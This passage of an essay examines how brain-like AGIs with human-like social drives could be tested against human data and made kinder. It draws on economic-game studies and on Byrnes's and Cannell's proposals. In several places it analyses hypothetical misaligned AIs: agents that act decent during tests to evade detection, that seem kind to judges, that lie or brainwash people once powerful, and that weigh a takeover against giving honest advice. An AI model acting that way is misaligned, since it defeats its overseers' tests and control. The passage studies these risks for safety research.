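A second difficulty is deciding which humans to match. In Engel's data, giving nothing became rarer with age and never happened among the elderly, whose most common gift was the entire sum. But *Aging and wisdom* also cites two later studies that found no significant link between age and giving. Women give about 4 percentage points more than men on average, with a gap of about 11 points when the recipient is a charity and 2.5 when it is an anonymous individual. A specification that matched 20-year-old men might fail against a sample of pensioners, so testers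 have to choose the reference population before they start.

Other games help separate generosity from caution. In the ultimatum game, the second player can reject the split, and then neither player gets anything. Proposers offer about 40% on average, and responders reject about 16% of offers. Comparing this with the dictator game suggests that perhaps 12 percentage points of the average offer come from fear of rejection or respect for the other player's power to refuse. To pass a matching test, the agents should offer more when the recipient can refuse, by about the same amount as people do.

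Onlookers sometimes behave in unflattering ways. In *Politeness and Compassion Differentially Predict Adherence to Fairness Norms*, 170 people saw how a dictator had divided a sum of money and could pay to reduce the dictator's earnings. When the dictator had given nothing, 51% paid to punish him. When he had shared equally, 14% still did, perhaps out of spite, confusion or a wish to come out ahead. In a separate game, participants could pay to compensate the recipient, and 68–70% did so when the dictator had given 10% or less. People were thus more willing to help a victim than to punish an offender, and a good specification should reproduce that pattern too.

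In the same study, dictators gave 34% on average and 28% of them kept everything. Engel found an average gift of about 28%, with about 36% keeping everything. The averages of two sets of human data can therefore differ by about 6 points, and a tolerance tighter than that could fail a group of real people.

A full test would also need data from public-goods games, in which players decide how much to put into a common pot that benefits everyone, and from people who feel little for anyone. Rare traits require large samples. Suppose one person in a hundred is severely callous. A sample of 54 people has a 58% chance of including no such person, and a sample of 104 has a 35% chance. Testers using such samples could pass a specification that produced no callous agents, or one that produced twice as many as it should.

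### Simulations scored against people

The study by Zhou and colleagues, in which language-model agents and 54 people answered the same questions, shows how far present simulations are from a real matching test. The researchers gave each of their 104 agents a written profile with an age, income and education drawn from national statistics, and scores for traits such as empathic concern drawn from bell curves based on published human norms. The variety among the agents was therefore partly an input to the simulation. In a test of a social-instinct specification, agents would have to become different through their drives and upbringings, and their variety would be part of what the test measured.

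Zhou and colleagues also examined why agents gave the ratings they did, using a statistical method that estimates how much each trait contributed to a prediction. For both people and agents built on GPT-4o, a general altruistic tendency counted most, followed by empathic concern. For agents built on DeepSeek-v3, empathic concern came first, and moral identity, the importance someone places on being moral, counted for more than it did in people. Among people, traits such as extraversion and neuroticism also mattered. An agent can therefore give ratings similar to people's while weighting the traits differently.

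The resemblance also weakened when circumstances changed. An economic incentive made people considerably more willing to help, but only the agents built on GPT-4o and DeepSeek-v3 responded to it reliably, and less strongly than people did. Qwen-2.5, whose average rating had been close to the human one, responded to the fewest interventions. In the punishment task, the GPT models punished at close to the human rate on average, but they punished very unfair splits more often than people did.

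In a further experiment, the researchers put 104 GPT-4o agents in a social network and gave a fifth of them an unfair share of the burden of helping. By the tenth of 30 rounds, most agents reported feeling more unfairly treated, including many who had not been affected at first, and willingness to help declined across the network. No humans took part, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would behave the same way.

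### How many circuits would be enough

Nobody has a complete list of human social instincts, and Byrnes doubts that researchers will reverse-engineer them perfectly. He thinks they can more realistically hope to understand something like the 20% of the circuitry that accounts for 80% of human social intuitions and behaviour. Besides the circuits behind the four drives described earlier, the brain probably has separate ones for loneliness, play, love, lust and the wish to be feared, among others. Byrnes sees basically no use for these additional circuits in AGI alignment.

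Researchers disagree about how many innate circuits there are. Byrnes suspects there are quite a few, including ones for detecting eye contact and for one or two kinds of disgust, which also plays a part in social emotions. But he is open to the possibility that the top two or three would reproduce the most important features of human social behaviour and that hundreds of others would add only subtle details. Another researcher, who debated this with him, thinks most social emotions emerge from learning on top of a smaller, simpler set of innate drives. He agrees that some empathy circuitry is innate, but expects it to be fragile because it depends on a learned understanding of other minds.

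A matching test could help settle this. Testers could start with Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward, raise a population of agents, and measure its distance from the human data. They would then add drives one at a time, raising a new population each time. They could stop once the agents were no further from people than one human sample is from another. The optimistic view would look right if that took three drives, and wrong if the distance was still large after thirty.

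Testers may stop too early, because a circuit that hardly matters in most situations may matter a great deal in a few. Disgust probably has little effect on how people divide ten euros, but it may affect how they treat someone who is ill. The opposite danger is that a specification with many adjustable drives could fit almost any set of figures, even if its drives were the wrong ones. Testers can guard against this by leaving some games out of the tuning. For example, they could tune a specification until its agents gave away about 27.5% in the giving version of the dictator game, and then check whether recipients kept about 35.5% in the taking version.

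### Agents outside the human range

The easy argument works only if an AGI is human-like in every respect, and Byrnes is almost certain that no social-instinct AGI will be. Such an AGI is unlikely to grow up with a human body in a human community. Its designers might give it ten times as many virtual neurons as would fit in a human skull, and their copy of the human instincts would be incomplete.

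The AGI would also live at a different speed. In Byrnes's rough illustration, a simulated brain runs a thousand times faster than a real one and gains 20 years of experience in about a week, though he says the true figure could be much lower or higher. Human carers could not keep up with that pace. Byrnes suggests that the AGI might do much of its social learning by watching videos, which designers could speed up. No human has grown up that way, so the AGI's childhood would be another difference between it and the people we know.

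Byrnes concludes that designers will need the hard argument. A defender of matching could reply that the hard argument gets easier when there are fewer differences. If agents without bodies matched people in every game, designers would have some evidence that bodies matter little, and could concentrate on speed and size. This reply is reasonable, but it depends on testing the differences one at a time and then together, because two changes that are harmless separately could be harmful in combination.

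### One bad draw, copied a million times

People raise their children one at a time, but a company can copy an AGI. Suppose a specification matches people well and 1% of its agents turn out severely callous. A company that raised a million agents separately would end up with about 10,000 callous ones. If it raised one agent and copied it a million times, it would have a 99% chance of getting no callous agents and a 1% chance of getting a million. The expected number is the same in both cases, but a society can usually cope with 10,000 callous members because the other 990,000 can catch and restrain them, whereas a million callous copies would have no other agents to restrain them.

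The company could test an agent before copying it. If its tests caught nine callous agents in ten and never rejected a decent one, the share of callous agents would fall tenfold, to about one in a thousand of those that pass. But a callous agent has a strong incentive to behave well during a test, so the tests may catch far fewer. The company would also have stopped using the matching standard, since it would be keeping only the better agents from a human-like population.

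Another remedy is to release many separately raised agents, so that the decent ones can watch the others. The outcome then depends on competition between them, and Byrnes expects competitive pressure to replace generous social-instinct AGIs with selfish, ruthless ones. A population that matched people would already contain some ruthless agents, and a company could copy those if it found they earned more money.

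Some of this risk would remain under any standard. Byrnes thinks that an AGI powerful enough to settle the future by itself is a single point of failure. He thinks the same of the truth-seeking AGI he favours, which would only advise people, because it could probably persuade them of anything. But matching makes the problem worse in one respect, because a specification that produced no callous agents would fail, whereas under the other two standards a callous agent counts against a specification.

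### Whether humans are a safe baseline

Even a perfect match would copy whatever makes humans unsafe. Whole brain emulation, a computer simulation of a particular person's brain built from a detailed scan, would be the extreme case, because an accurate emulation would pass any matching test that the person would pass. But Byrnes thinks emulations would have some of the same alignment problems as social-instinct AGIs, particularly with imbalances of power and new technology. He also expects it to be hard to get them running without dangerous long-term personality changes.

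One reason to worry is that people have limited power to act on their preferences. Someone who loves order and someone who loves spontaneity can share a city without much trouble, because neither can remake it entirely. If one of them could, a small difference in taste would become a large difference in how everyone lived. Ordinary human behaviour is weak evidence about what people would do with that much power, because almost nobody has ever had it.

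Human values also change over time, which Byrnes thinks poses a dilemma for designers. If they permanently fix some of an AGI's values, such as the belief that torture is bad, they prevent moral progress and make the system brittle. If they fix none, they cannot predict what the AGI will want after radical changes in technology and knowledge. He leans towards leaving the values open, because people's values are already open to change. But an AGI that thinks much faster than we do might go through centuries' worth of such change before anyone noticed.

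We cannot be sure where human values would end up either. Few people today would force someone into a machine that supplied only pleasant experiences. In a dialogue by Byrnes, a pessimist suspects that humanity may drift towards something like this in the long run. An optimist replies that human culture drifts because nobody is steering it, whereas a single very capable AGI could see where it was heading and deliberately protect what it valued. That is possible, but such an AGI would differ from people in an important way, and human data could not show how well it would use that foresight.

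The computer scientist Wei Dai describes a more basic kind of change, an ontological crisis, in which an agent discovers that the world is not made of the things its goals refer to. Dai argued in 2012 that losing faith in God hardly qualifies, because the former believer still lives in a world of people and objects. Learning to see the world as nothing but microscopic particles would be a much greater change, since it is unclear what a goal such as "make my friends happy" means in those terms. Byrnes, who quotes Dai's remark, thinks such severe changes could come from thinking hard about philosophy, without any new technology.

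Byrnes points out that humanity would face these problems even if nobody built an AGI. An AGI with human instincts might therefore be no worse than the people it replaced, which is some comfort if the alternative is an AGI with no concern for anyone. But it might reach those conditions far sooner than we would, and with more power to act on its mistakes. A matching test could not show in advance how it would behave there, because no human has lived in those conditions to provide data to match.

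## Exceeding typical human kindness

To exceed typical human kindness, designers would edit the human drives before installing them. Byrnes expects that they would want to leave out the instincts behind schadenfreude, rage and lust for power. He thinks they could also strengthen compassion, possibly beyond the level found in any human. But these edits may have side effects, and very strong compassion is itself dangerous.

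### Editing the drives

The simplest edit, described earlier, keeps s positive in the formula r = s × a × f so that the agent never treats anyone as an enemy. To strengthen compassion, programmers would multiply Sympathy Reward by a constant, k. An agent with k = 2 would be twice as distressed by a friend's pain as one with k = 1.

Byrnes thinks the hostile drives can be removed because he suspects that separate groups of cells in the hypothalamus produce the friendly and hostile reactions, even if the two groups work in similar ways. He also points out that sociopaths, autistic people and everyone else differ greatly in how strong their social drives are, yet all three groups include clever people who accomplish difficult things. Competence therefore doesn't seem to require any particular mix of drives.

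Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward are harder to separate because, in Byrnes's theory, they share circuits. Strengthening those circuits would make an agent both more compassionate and more eager for praise. Programmers could give each reward its own multiplier, but only if they could tell when the agent believes that someone is thinking about it. Whenever they got this wrong, part of the boost meant for compassion would make the agent more eager for praise instead.

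An agent with no enemies also enjoys the pleasure of cruel people. Suppose 30 spectators each gain 1 unit of pleasure from watching a bully humiliate someone, and the victim loses 20. If the agent counts everyone equally, the total is +10 and it enjoys the scene. Many people would side with the victim partly because they turn against the crowd. Byrnes argues that an AGI could oppose bullies out of sympathy for their victims, but in this example the agent's sympathy for the spectators outweighs its sympathy for the victim. Designers could make the agent ignore pleasure in another's pain, but it would have to recognise such pleasure reliably.

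Byrnes is more worried about empathy, because an agent that lacks an emotion may simulate it badly in others. An agent that had never felt envy might not see that one colleague was sabotaging another out of envy, and might comfort the saboteur. The labelled emotion concepts described earlier might let it recognise a feeling it doesn't have, but Byrnes is unsure whether the rest of his plan would work in an agent without human-like emotions.

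Jacob Cannell, another writer on brain-like AGI, says in *LOVE in a simbox is all you need* (2022) that an AGI would hardly suffer from lacking most emotions, and asks whether we would call a person inhuman for lacking fear, anger, jealousy, pride or envy. Byrnes would happily drop envy if he could, but he needs to keep pride because he thinks pride in being honest and respectful stops human compassion from becoming ruthless.

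Some good and bad instincts may also be impossible to separate. Cannell treats anger, jealousy, vengeance and the sense of justice as versions of one mechanism, which makes people punish wrongdoers even when doing so harms them. If he is right, a designer who removed vengeance might lose some of the sense of justice too. Similarly, Byrnes doesn't want status-seeking in an AGI, but he traces both it and norm-following to the same drive, Approval Reward.

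### How much sympathy is enough

Roughly, Sympathy Reward makes an agent want people to feel more pleasure and less displeasure, which is different from wanting them to have the lives they would choose. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes says that a very powerful agent with only this drive might strap everyone to tables on heroin drips, or kill us all and fill the universe with "hedonium", matter arranged to feel as much pleasure as possible. He thinks the vast majority of people would reject such a future. He would like people to be able to live a normal life or become something radically different, whichever they want.

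In humans, Approval Reward pushes the other way, because people take pride in following norms and respecting one another's wishes. Byrnes's optimist and pessimist, who disagreed about where human culture is heading, also disagree about whether this would hold in an AGI. The pessimist fears that an AGI that wanted both to create hedonium and to follow social norms might gradually shift the norms until they permitted hedonium, perhaps without intending to. The optimist replies that an agent that took pride in respecting people would notice that it was changing their culture, and would object.

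The optimist also argues that an acceptable strength for Sympathy Reward must exist. An extremely strong Sympathy Reward makes the agent ruthless and an extremely weak one has no effect, so some strength in between should have an important effect without overriding everything else. The pessimist answers that this argument isn't conclusive and doesn't help anyone who doesn't know the right strength. Byrnes agrees that the right strength is an open question, though he no longer thinks the problem is unsolvable in principle.

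The argument doesn't always hold, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an agent loses 1 unit of reward by helping a stranger, who becomes happier by 5 units. If the agent's sympathy has strength k, it helps when 5k is more than 1, so k must be above 0.2. Now suppose the agent could force someone into a bliss machine that makes him happier by 95 units, but would lose 50 units of pride by acting against his wishes. It forces him in when 95k is more than 50, so k must be below about 0.53 for it to respect his refusal. With k between 0.2 and 0.53, the agent helps people and respects their refusals.

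If the agent then invents a better machine that adds 295 units, the upper limit falls to 0.17, which is below the lower limit, so no acceptable setting is left. Designers could bring the range back by strengthening pride, since a penalty of 100 units would raise the upper limit to 0.34. But the limits would still depend on what the agent could do to people as well as on its settings, so a range that testers found in a simple simulated village might not exist elsewhere.

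The pass mark therefore needs an upper limit. The formula given earlier only compares mean caring weights, so it rewards ever stronger sympathy. If testers measured losses by how people feel, an agent that would force everyone into bliss could get an excellent score. Testers should instead measure a loss by what the person would choose, so that forced bliss counts as a loss to anyone who refuses it.

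The test should also give agents opportunities to make others happier against their wishes, and a specification should fail if its agents often do so. For this to work, the simulated people must want things other than pleasure. The test must also allow for justified interference, since a good parent stops a toddler from running into traffic.

Byrnes sees a similar limit for an AGI that only advises people. If it cared too much about the future, it would try to escape control and act on its own, and if it cared too little, it would not focus on important problems. He tentatively thinks a balance is possible because some humans seem to have found one.

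### When kinder agents leave everyone worse off

Even without bliss machines, too much altruism can make a group poorer. The group gains whenever an agent gives up less than the loss it spares another. An agent with a caring weight of w = 0.4 refuses to give up 6 units to spare someone a loss of 10, though doing so would leave the group 4 units better off. An agent with w = 2 gives up 15 units to spare someone a loss of 10, leaving the group 5 units worse off. Only an agent with w = 1 makes a sacrifice exactly when the group does not lose by it.

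Two such altruists can do even worse together. Suppose two agents with w = 2 have one parcel of food, and a tenth of what remains spoils each time it changes hands. Each would rather the other had it, so they keep passing it back and forth. After ten handovers, only about 35% of the food is left.

Researchers who train several learning agents together sometimes add prosocial terms to the agents' rewards. One kind of term is based on social value orientation, a psychological measure that expresses caring as an angle. An agent at 0° cares only about itself, one at 45° weighs itself and others equally, and one at 90° cares only about others. The caring weight w is the tangent of the angle, so w = 1 at 45°. In the simple model, the group's total rises as the angle approaches 45° and falls beyond it. An agent close to 90° would also have little reason to learn to feed itself.

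Another kind of reward term, inequity aversion, penalizes an agent for having more than others, and usually also for having less. Suppose each unit of food is worth one unit of reward, and an agent loses b units of reward for every unit of food it has beyond what its neighbour has. If b is greater than 1, the agent gains reward by destroying its own food until it is level with the neighbour, which helps nobody. The penalty for having less resembles envy, and an agent can reduce it by damaging what its neighbour has. A population that shares its food and one that wastes it could therefore score equally well on equality, so testers should record the total amount of food as well as how evenly the agents divide it.

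Qi and colleagues measured human weights that fell below zero towards the people participants felt most distant from. An agent that gave everyone a weight between 0.5 and 1 would be much kinder than most people to strangers and rivals.

### Whose feelings count

Designers also have to decide on an agent's moral circle, the beings it should be kind to. Byrnes thinks humans are born with simple detectors for faces, ways of walking, speech sounds and soft touch. Family members reliably trigger these detectors and bacteria reliably do not. Individuals and cultures disagree about the cases in between, such as flies.

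The line also moves during a person's life. Someone who thinks of bees as automatons may start to care about them after reading a blog post, or because her friends do. Byrnes speculates that a much larger change happened in the Near East between about 1300 and 800 BC. Before then, he suggests, lifelike images generally seemed alive to adults, and Mesopotamians fed and dressed their statues of gods and took them to visit other statues. If he is right, the moral circles of whole societies can change while their innate drives stay the same.

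Stronger sympathy might even lead the agent to care about fewer people. People sometimes escape the discomfort of another's pain by ceasing to care about him, and the temptation grows with the discomfort. Fixing *s* at a positive value stops the agent from seeing a sufferer as an enemy, but the agent could still come to see him as unimportant, which would bring *a* in the formula close to zero. Byrnes would like to make paying attention to people rewarding in itself, which would counter this temptation. Programmers could also stop *a* from falling below some minimum whenever the agent detected a human face or voice.

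Byrnes is inclined to tune an AGI to care about people and not animals, although human detectors seem to respond to charismatic animals too. The AGI would then treat animals well to the extent that people wanted it to, and he says people mostly do want animals treated well when they have to give up nothing for it. But kindness to animals often does require giving something up. Eggs from better-treated hens, for example, cost more. On this plan the AGI would treat animals no better than people were willing to pay for, so on this point a specification could not exceed typical human kindness.

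Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, takes the opposite view. He told the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel that there is a case for thinking an AI that cares about all sentient life would be easier to build than one that cares only about humans (*Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview*, 2025). He argued that the AI would itself be sentient and that people already feel some empathy for animals, though arguably not enough. He thinks this empathy arises because we model others with the same circuit we use to model ourselves, which is the most efficient way to do it.

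This is close to Millidge's argument that empathy comes naturally from how brains learn, so Byrnes's objection applies here too. An agent can use one circuit to understand two beings and still learn to feel differently about them. The human example also supports both sides, since people who love their dogs often eat pigs.

Counting all sentient life could have results that few people would want. In a world with 8 billion people and 80 billion sentient AIs, an agent that cared equally about every sentient being would direct about 91% of its concern to the AIs. That might be right, but whether we should call the agent kinder than a typical human is a moral question that no experiment can settle.

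Before the test, testers could at least list the kinds of beings that the agents will meet and state an acceptable range of caring weights for each. The list should include people from unfamiliar groups, animals, and lifelike dolls that feel nothing. After the test, they could change what an agent's friends believe about one of these groups and measure the agent's caring weights again, because weights that change with friends' opinions may drift from what the designers intended.

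### Copying unusually kind people

Designers could exceed typical human kindness while staying within the human range by copying the kindest people. The personality research that Byrnes has in mind could help with this. He compares a person's genes to an AGI's source code and the adult character to its trained model. A detailed theory of how one produces the other would let programmers choose settings that lead to, for example, sincere respect for other people's preferences.

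An agent kinder than the typical person may still fall within the human range. If the invented bell curve from the earlier worked example were accurate, about one person in 740 would have a caring weight of 1 or more. A programmer who wanted an agent with a weight of 1 would then be copying a rare kind of person, and researchers could study such people's friends, careers and mistakes.

People who have given a kidney to a stranger are an obvious group to study first. But a donation is a single choice, and people could make it out of sympathy, religious duty, pride or admiration for a friend who donated. AGIs with these different motives would behave differently once the friend or the religion was absent. Researchers would need to compare how donors and similar non-donors treat strangers, rivals and people they dislike, with and without an audience. They would also need to identify the drives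 behind any difference, because programmers can copy only drives.

A combination of drives might be outside the human range even if each drive is within it. If a designer sets three independent drives to the level of the top 1% of people, only one person in a million has all three that strong, or about 8,000 people alive today. With five drives it is one in ten billion, so there may be nobody to study. Some combinations would be less rare, because drives that share a circuit would tend to be strong in the same people. But a designer who kept adding virtues would soon have an agent unlike anyone who has ever lived, and would lose the main advantage of copying people.

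### Improving on the brain by trial and error

Cannell wants to improve on human empathy mainly by testing many designs in simulation. He calls the goal LOVE, for "Learning Other's Values or Empowerment". His agents would start selfish, because he thinks any intelligent learner first needs a drive to gain knowledge and keep its options open, which he calls empowerment. As they grew up among other agents, they would have to learn what those agents wanted in order to predict them. The remaining step would be to connect this knowledge to their motivation, so that they came to want others to succeed.

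Cannell thinks evolution solved this with what he calls correlation-guided proxy matching. A baby is born with a crude face detector that responds to little more than the arrangement of a smiley face. As the baby learns, its brain develops a much better model of faces. The old and new circuits tend to be active at the same moments, so the brain can use that correlation to identify the new circuit and connect the old one to it. Cannell suspects that signs of emotion, such as facial expressions and tone of voice, do the same job for empathy. Engineers could take a shortcut that was unavailable to evolution by training some early agents, finding the circuits that represent what others want, and building those circuits into the next generation from birth.

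The switch from selfishness to altruism has to be well timed. If it came too early, agents might not yet understand others well enough to help them, and their own learning could suffer. If it came too late, they might become powerful while still selfish. Cannell therefore expects altruism scores to rise and fall as agents mature, and points out that some very altruistic adults were selfish children.

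Panels of human judges would score the agents by watching them in situations where their actions mattered a great deal to others. Narrower AI systems would learn to predict the judges' ratings so that testing could expand. The agents would not know that anyone was judging them, and the ratings would never serve as their reward, so they would have no reason to perform for the judges. This method needs no human comparison group, which helps because few people are much kinder than the kindest people we know of. But it depends on judges who can tell real kindness from a good imitation.

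Cannell describes his target in several ways that don't quite agree. He thinks loose inspiration from the brain should eventually produce "superhuman alignment", just as it has produced superhuman performance at other tasks. He also says the practical goal is to match the most altruistic humans, because perfect alignment is out of reach. Elsewhere he says AGIs with these designs would be safe to release "relative to deploying new humans", meaning roughly as safe as letting another generation grow up.

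That last baseline sets a much lower bar than the other two. A typical newborn grows up to be a typical person, so an agent could meet this baseline without exceeding typical human kindness. The comparison also leaves out much of the danger, because an AGI, unlike a new human, might be far more capable than those around it and exist in thousands of copies. In *Blog post review* (2022), a reviewer on the Bayesian Investor blog reads Cannell as mostly taking for granted that AGIs needn't be much better aligned than people are, an assumption the reviewer considers critical. Whether the assumption holds depends on disputed questions, such as whether a few AGIs could take over the world and whether AGIs would cooperate against us.

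The reviewer also doubts that trial and error would be feasible. Evolution had perhaps half a billion years to find the innate nudges that make people altruistic, and finding replacements might take an enormous number of simulations. Cannell estimated in 2022 that a cluster of 1,000 graphics processors could run 100 to 1,000 agents at once, but only if they shared most of their skills and memories. Agents that share this much are poorly suited to comparing many different sets of instincts. The reviewer thinks a small village might be enough to reveal many kinds of psychopathy, but that showing how an agent treats outsiders would take a larger society.

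Testing on that scale would create many agents, including cruel ones and their victims. Cannell suggests that designers could avoid or fake some of the suffering and store every agent of moral worth for later revival. He estimated that storing a mind with as much data as a human brain would cost about $100 a year. Storage would not help victims while the test was running.

Cannell's agents would try to increase other people's power to shape their own futures, rather than their pleasure. This seems to rule out strapping people to tables on heroin drips, because that would leave them very few options. In *My take on Jacob Cannell's take on AGI safety* (2022), Byrnes argues that it creates a new problem. People want power so that they can spend it on things like friendship, beauty and fun, but an agent that always wanted them to have more power later would never want them to spend any. It might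 even alter people so that they no longer wanted to spend it. For example, it might replace trust between friends with an efficient system of automatic contracts and remove the feelings that the contracts had made unnecessary.

Cannell replied that the agent could aim to give people as much power as possible by a certain date, such as 2048, and not care how they used it afterwards. It could also learn what people want in the short term and work from a cautious definition of humanity that ruled out large changes to us. Byrnes accepted that an agent with a fixed target date would not have the hoarding problem. He still preferred an agent that cared about human flourishing directly, since it would empower people whenever that helped them flourish.

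Byrnes strongly supports testing in simulations and thinks researchers should already be building the tools for it, but he disagrees with Cannell about how much such tests can prove. Designers who have a good theory of why their agents should be kind can use a simulation to test the theory and look for the failures it predicts. If they only try settings until something works, they can't know which differences between the simulation and reality matter. Those differences would be large, because Cannell would keep his agents ignorant of computers and of much else that a real AGI would know.

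Cannell replied that theory is ideal, but tinkering drove most of the progress in deep learning. He also said that people born in the year 0 and in the year 2000 seem about equally well aligned, so a good design should survive a change as large as the one between those dates. Byrnes thinks Cannell undersells himself, because Cannell's plan already contains fairly specific ideas about how agents could become kind and how this could fail.

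Tinkering has a further weakness when the goal is to exceed human kindness rather than match it. Suppose designers try 1,000 specifications and keep the one with the highest kindness score. If errors in the scores vary as much across specifications as real kindness does, on average only half of the winner's lead over the average specification is real. The rest comes from luck or from agents seeming kinder to the judges than they are. Retesting with fresh agents would remove the luck, but agents that had learned to seem kind would seem kind again.

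## Staying caring when the agent holds the power

An agent can treat its equals well without caring about them. Suppose two agents trade every day, each gains 2 units of food from every trade, and there is always a 90% chance that the arrangement will last another day. Each agent can then expect to gain 18 units from future trades. An agent with a caring weight of zero would not steal 10 units from its partner today, because the theft would end the partnership. If the partner falls ill and can no longer trade, the same agent would steal the food.

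A power asymmetry is a situation in which one agent can harm another without being discovered, being punished or losing a useful partner. People might one day be the weaker side in such a situation with a brain-like AGI. Good behaviour among equals would then be weak evidence of how the AGI would treat people, because equals can retaliate, complain or walk away. The robustness standard therefore requires testers to put agents in positions of power and measure their caring weight there.

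### The argument about getting caught

Byrnes says he went back and forth for a long time on whether human-like kindness depends on some chance of getting caught. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* presents the question as another dialogue between his pessimist and his optimist.

The pessimist begins with a theory, popular in Byrnes's professional circles, that people mostly act to maximise their future prestige and hide this from themselves. The pessimist thinks the theory explains less than its supporters claim, but that prestige is a real motive and sometimes a very important one. A superintelligent machine with the same motive would want people to admire it. It could get far more admiration by brainwashing people than by deserving it, and more still by altering their brains so they could feel greater adoration.

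The second example is Byrnes's own honesty. When Byrnes is tempted to say something dishonest, he pictures someone catching him and feels ashamed. He pictures this only because getting caught is at least slightly plausible. A machine that kept gaining power and intelligence could eventually devise lies that nobody could detect, and then nothing would stop it from lying. The pessimist concludes that Approval Reward can produce some cooperation among people of comparable power, who can catch and shame one another, but cannot make a superintelligence nice to humans.

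The optimist agrees that some of the desires that grow out of Approval Reward are like this, but not all. He points to *“Act-based approval-directed agents”* (2026), where Byrnes discusses AGIs that would not lie to their supervisors because the supervisors would not want them to. People can care how they would look to Jesus, or to a cartoon character. Someone who behaves well for the sake of a cartoon character has no reason to brainwash it, because it does not exist. The pessimist objects that some people write fan fiction in which the character compliments them, and the optimist replies that this is very uncommon.

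A more serious problem with imaginary judges is that the person imagining them decides what they approve of, even though nobody can brainwash them. Both sides in a war can be sure that God is with them. An imagined friend may accept a bad excuse that a real friend might challenge. An agent that answered only to an imagined audience would need that audience's standards to stay fixed without anyone outside to correct them.

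The pessimist also argues that pride may be enough for a while, but in the long run people need real experiences of winning approval and getting caught. He says people start behaving in strange or harmful ways when they have no social contact, and also when they have unchecked power over others. The optimist cites Lee Kuan Yew as a counterexample. Lee had great though not absolute power in Singapore for 30 years and, in the optimist's view, stayed fairly sane and humble. The optimist also suggests that the need for real contact might come from some adjustable setting in the brain, which designers could change in an AGI.

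The pessimist doubts this because of what Byrnes calls the visceral reaction updating dilemma. A visceral reaction is a learned, immediate sense that something is good or bad. Suppose an agent has learned to recoil from lying because its early lies upset people. If it keeps learning after it gains power, it may tell undetected lies that please everyone, and its dislike of lying may fade. If the designers switch off this kind of learning, the reaction stays the same while the agent's understanding of the world changes, until the reaction no longer means what it used to. The optimist sets the problem aside without answering it. Byrnes would mostly let the learning continue, just as he would leave an AGI's values open. On that plan, a test that ended on the day an agent gained power would miss the most dangerous period.

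The optimist's last argument concerns Byrnes's honesty. Byrnes worries about being caught in a lie even by someone who would not much mind. But when he is confident that he is right, disagreeing with someone in public hardly bothers him, even if he knows it will annoy them and lower their opinion of him. If he mainly feared disapproval, we would expect the opposite. The optimist concludes that Byrnes takes pride in being honest and correct, and fears falling short of that, in private as well as in public.

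Byrnes also warns against confusing caution with niceness. A ruthless AGI that dreaded getting caught would wait until it had a very good plan. A commenter on his post disagreed, arguing that a sufficiently risk-averse AI would accept a modest guaranteed reward for cooperating rather than gamble on a takeover. Byrnes replied with a toy example in which an AI's makers ask it to help prevent a catastrophe. It can rebel, with a 50% chance of success, or give honest advice, which people may not follow. Failure is equally bad for the AI either way, and a successful takeover is better for it than successful advice, so it can prefer honesty only if its advice has more than a 50% chance of working. If its chance of a successful takeover rose to 95%, its advice would need more than a 95% chance. Caution therefore restrains an AI less as its chance of a successful takeover rises.

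Byrnes concludes that some virtues can survive an extreme imbalance of power, but that they do not arise automatically and depend on how the agent acquires them. His evidence is thin, consisting mostly of introspection by one man, who describes himself as more neurotic than most, and one statesman's career. But the optimist's observation about public disagreement suggests a useful test of whether an agent still tells the truth when a lie would please its audience, and whether it still does so when nobody could ever check.

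### Pride that starts with people and pride that starts with tastes

Byrnes describes two ways an agent could come to take pride in a virtue, using the example of Bob, who becomes a proud wine connoisseur. On the "person-first" path, people Bob admires, such as his best friends or favourite celebrities, love wine. Approval Reward makes their reaction to his wine talk pleasant, even when he only imagines it, and being a connoisseur becomes part of how he sees himself.

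On the "desire-first" path, Bob loves the taste of wine. Byrnes suggests two mechanisms that could turn this into pride, and both may operate at once. In the first, Bob gets excited when he sees someone else enthuse about wine, and the excitement blends into admiration for that person. Approval Reward then makes him proud to be someone such people would like. The second is a kind of cross-talk between Bob's thoughts about his own pleasure and his thoughts about other people. Byrnes used to describe this as the mistake of assuming that others share one's tastes, which a clever AGI would soon stop making. He now leans towards thinking that it doesn't depend on a false belief, so it could last in a very intelligent machine, but he is still quite uncertain.

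The person-first path has the advantage that designers can choose whose approval an AGI wants. But if they choose a man called Hugh, they still have little control over which of his preferences it picks up. Hugh will sometimes approve when the AGI has been honest and sometimes when it has not, so it would learn to want his expressed approval whether or not it had been honest. Byrnes expects the result to be something like an ordinary drive for status, in an agent that would happily lie and cheat to win praise. Designers might hope to freeze the AGI's motives after it learns honest ways of pleasing Hugh but before it discovers dishonest ones. Byrnes doubts this would work because, as noted earlier, he expects the appearance of honesty to come first.

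He prefers the desire-first path, which he thinks led from his own dislike of confusion to his honesty. If an AGI could follow it, growing power would threaten its honesty less. An agent that wants to seem honest gets better at seeming honest as it gets cleverer, whereas one that dislikes muddle and deception for their own sake gains nothing from fooling people more skilfully. But an honest agent need not be kind, since it could truthfully tell people that it was about to take their food.

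Byrnes thinks compassion may also have a desire-first path. Everyone learns from experience that it is good to be around people who are compassionate towards them and those they love, and this turns into pride in being compassionate oneself. But children learn how much kindness matters by needing it. A powerful AGI that had never been hungry, ill or at anyone's mercy might never learn this, so designers may have to make it weak and dependent at first. That can't be sufficient, because human tyrants were also dependent as children.

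Byrnes's pessimist voice is terrified that anyone would trust such a convoluted chain of drives to stay stable under unprecedented imbalances of power, while his optimist voice is encouraged that studying people revealed it at all and wonders what else researchers have missed. Tests could give both sides evidence. Researchers could raise one population of agents whose elders admire honesty and another with a strong dislike of confusion, then replace the elders with ones who admire successful liars. If Byrnes is right, person-first pride should shift towards lying much more than desire-first pride does.

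### People with power in the laboratory

In Plato's *Republic*, Glaucon claims that nobody would stay just if they had a ring that made them invisible. Hoffman, McCabe and colleagues (1991), in *Preferences, Property Rights and Anonymity in Bargaining Games*, created similar anonymity in the dictator game. In each session another participant, acting as monitor, handed out 14 envelopes. Twelve contained ten one-dollar bills and ten blank slips of paper, and two contained only slips. Each dictator opened an envelope inside a large cardboard box, kept as many bills as they liked and left slips in their place, so that all the envelopes felt equally thick. If a recipient found only paper, neither the recipient nor the experimenters could tell whether the dictator had kept all the money or had never had any.

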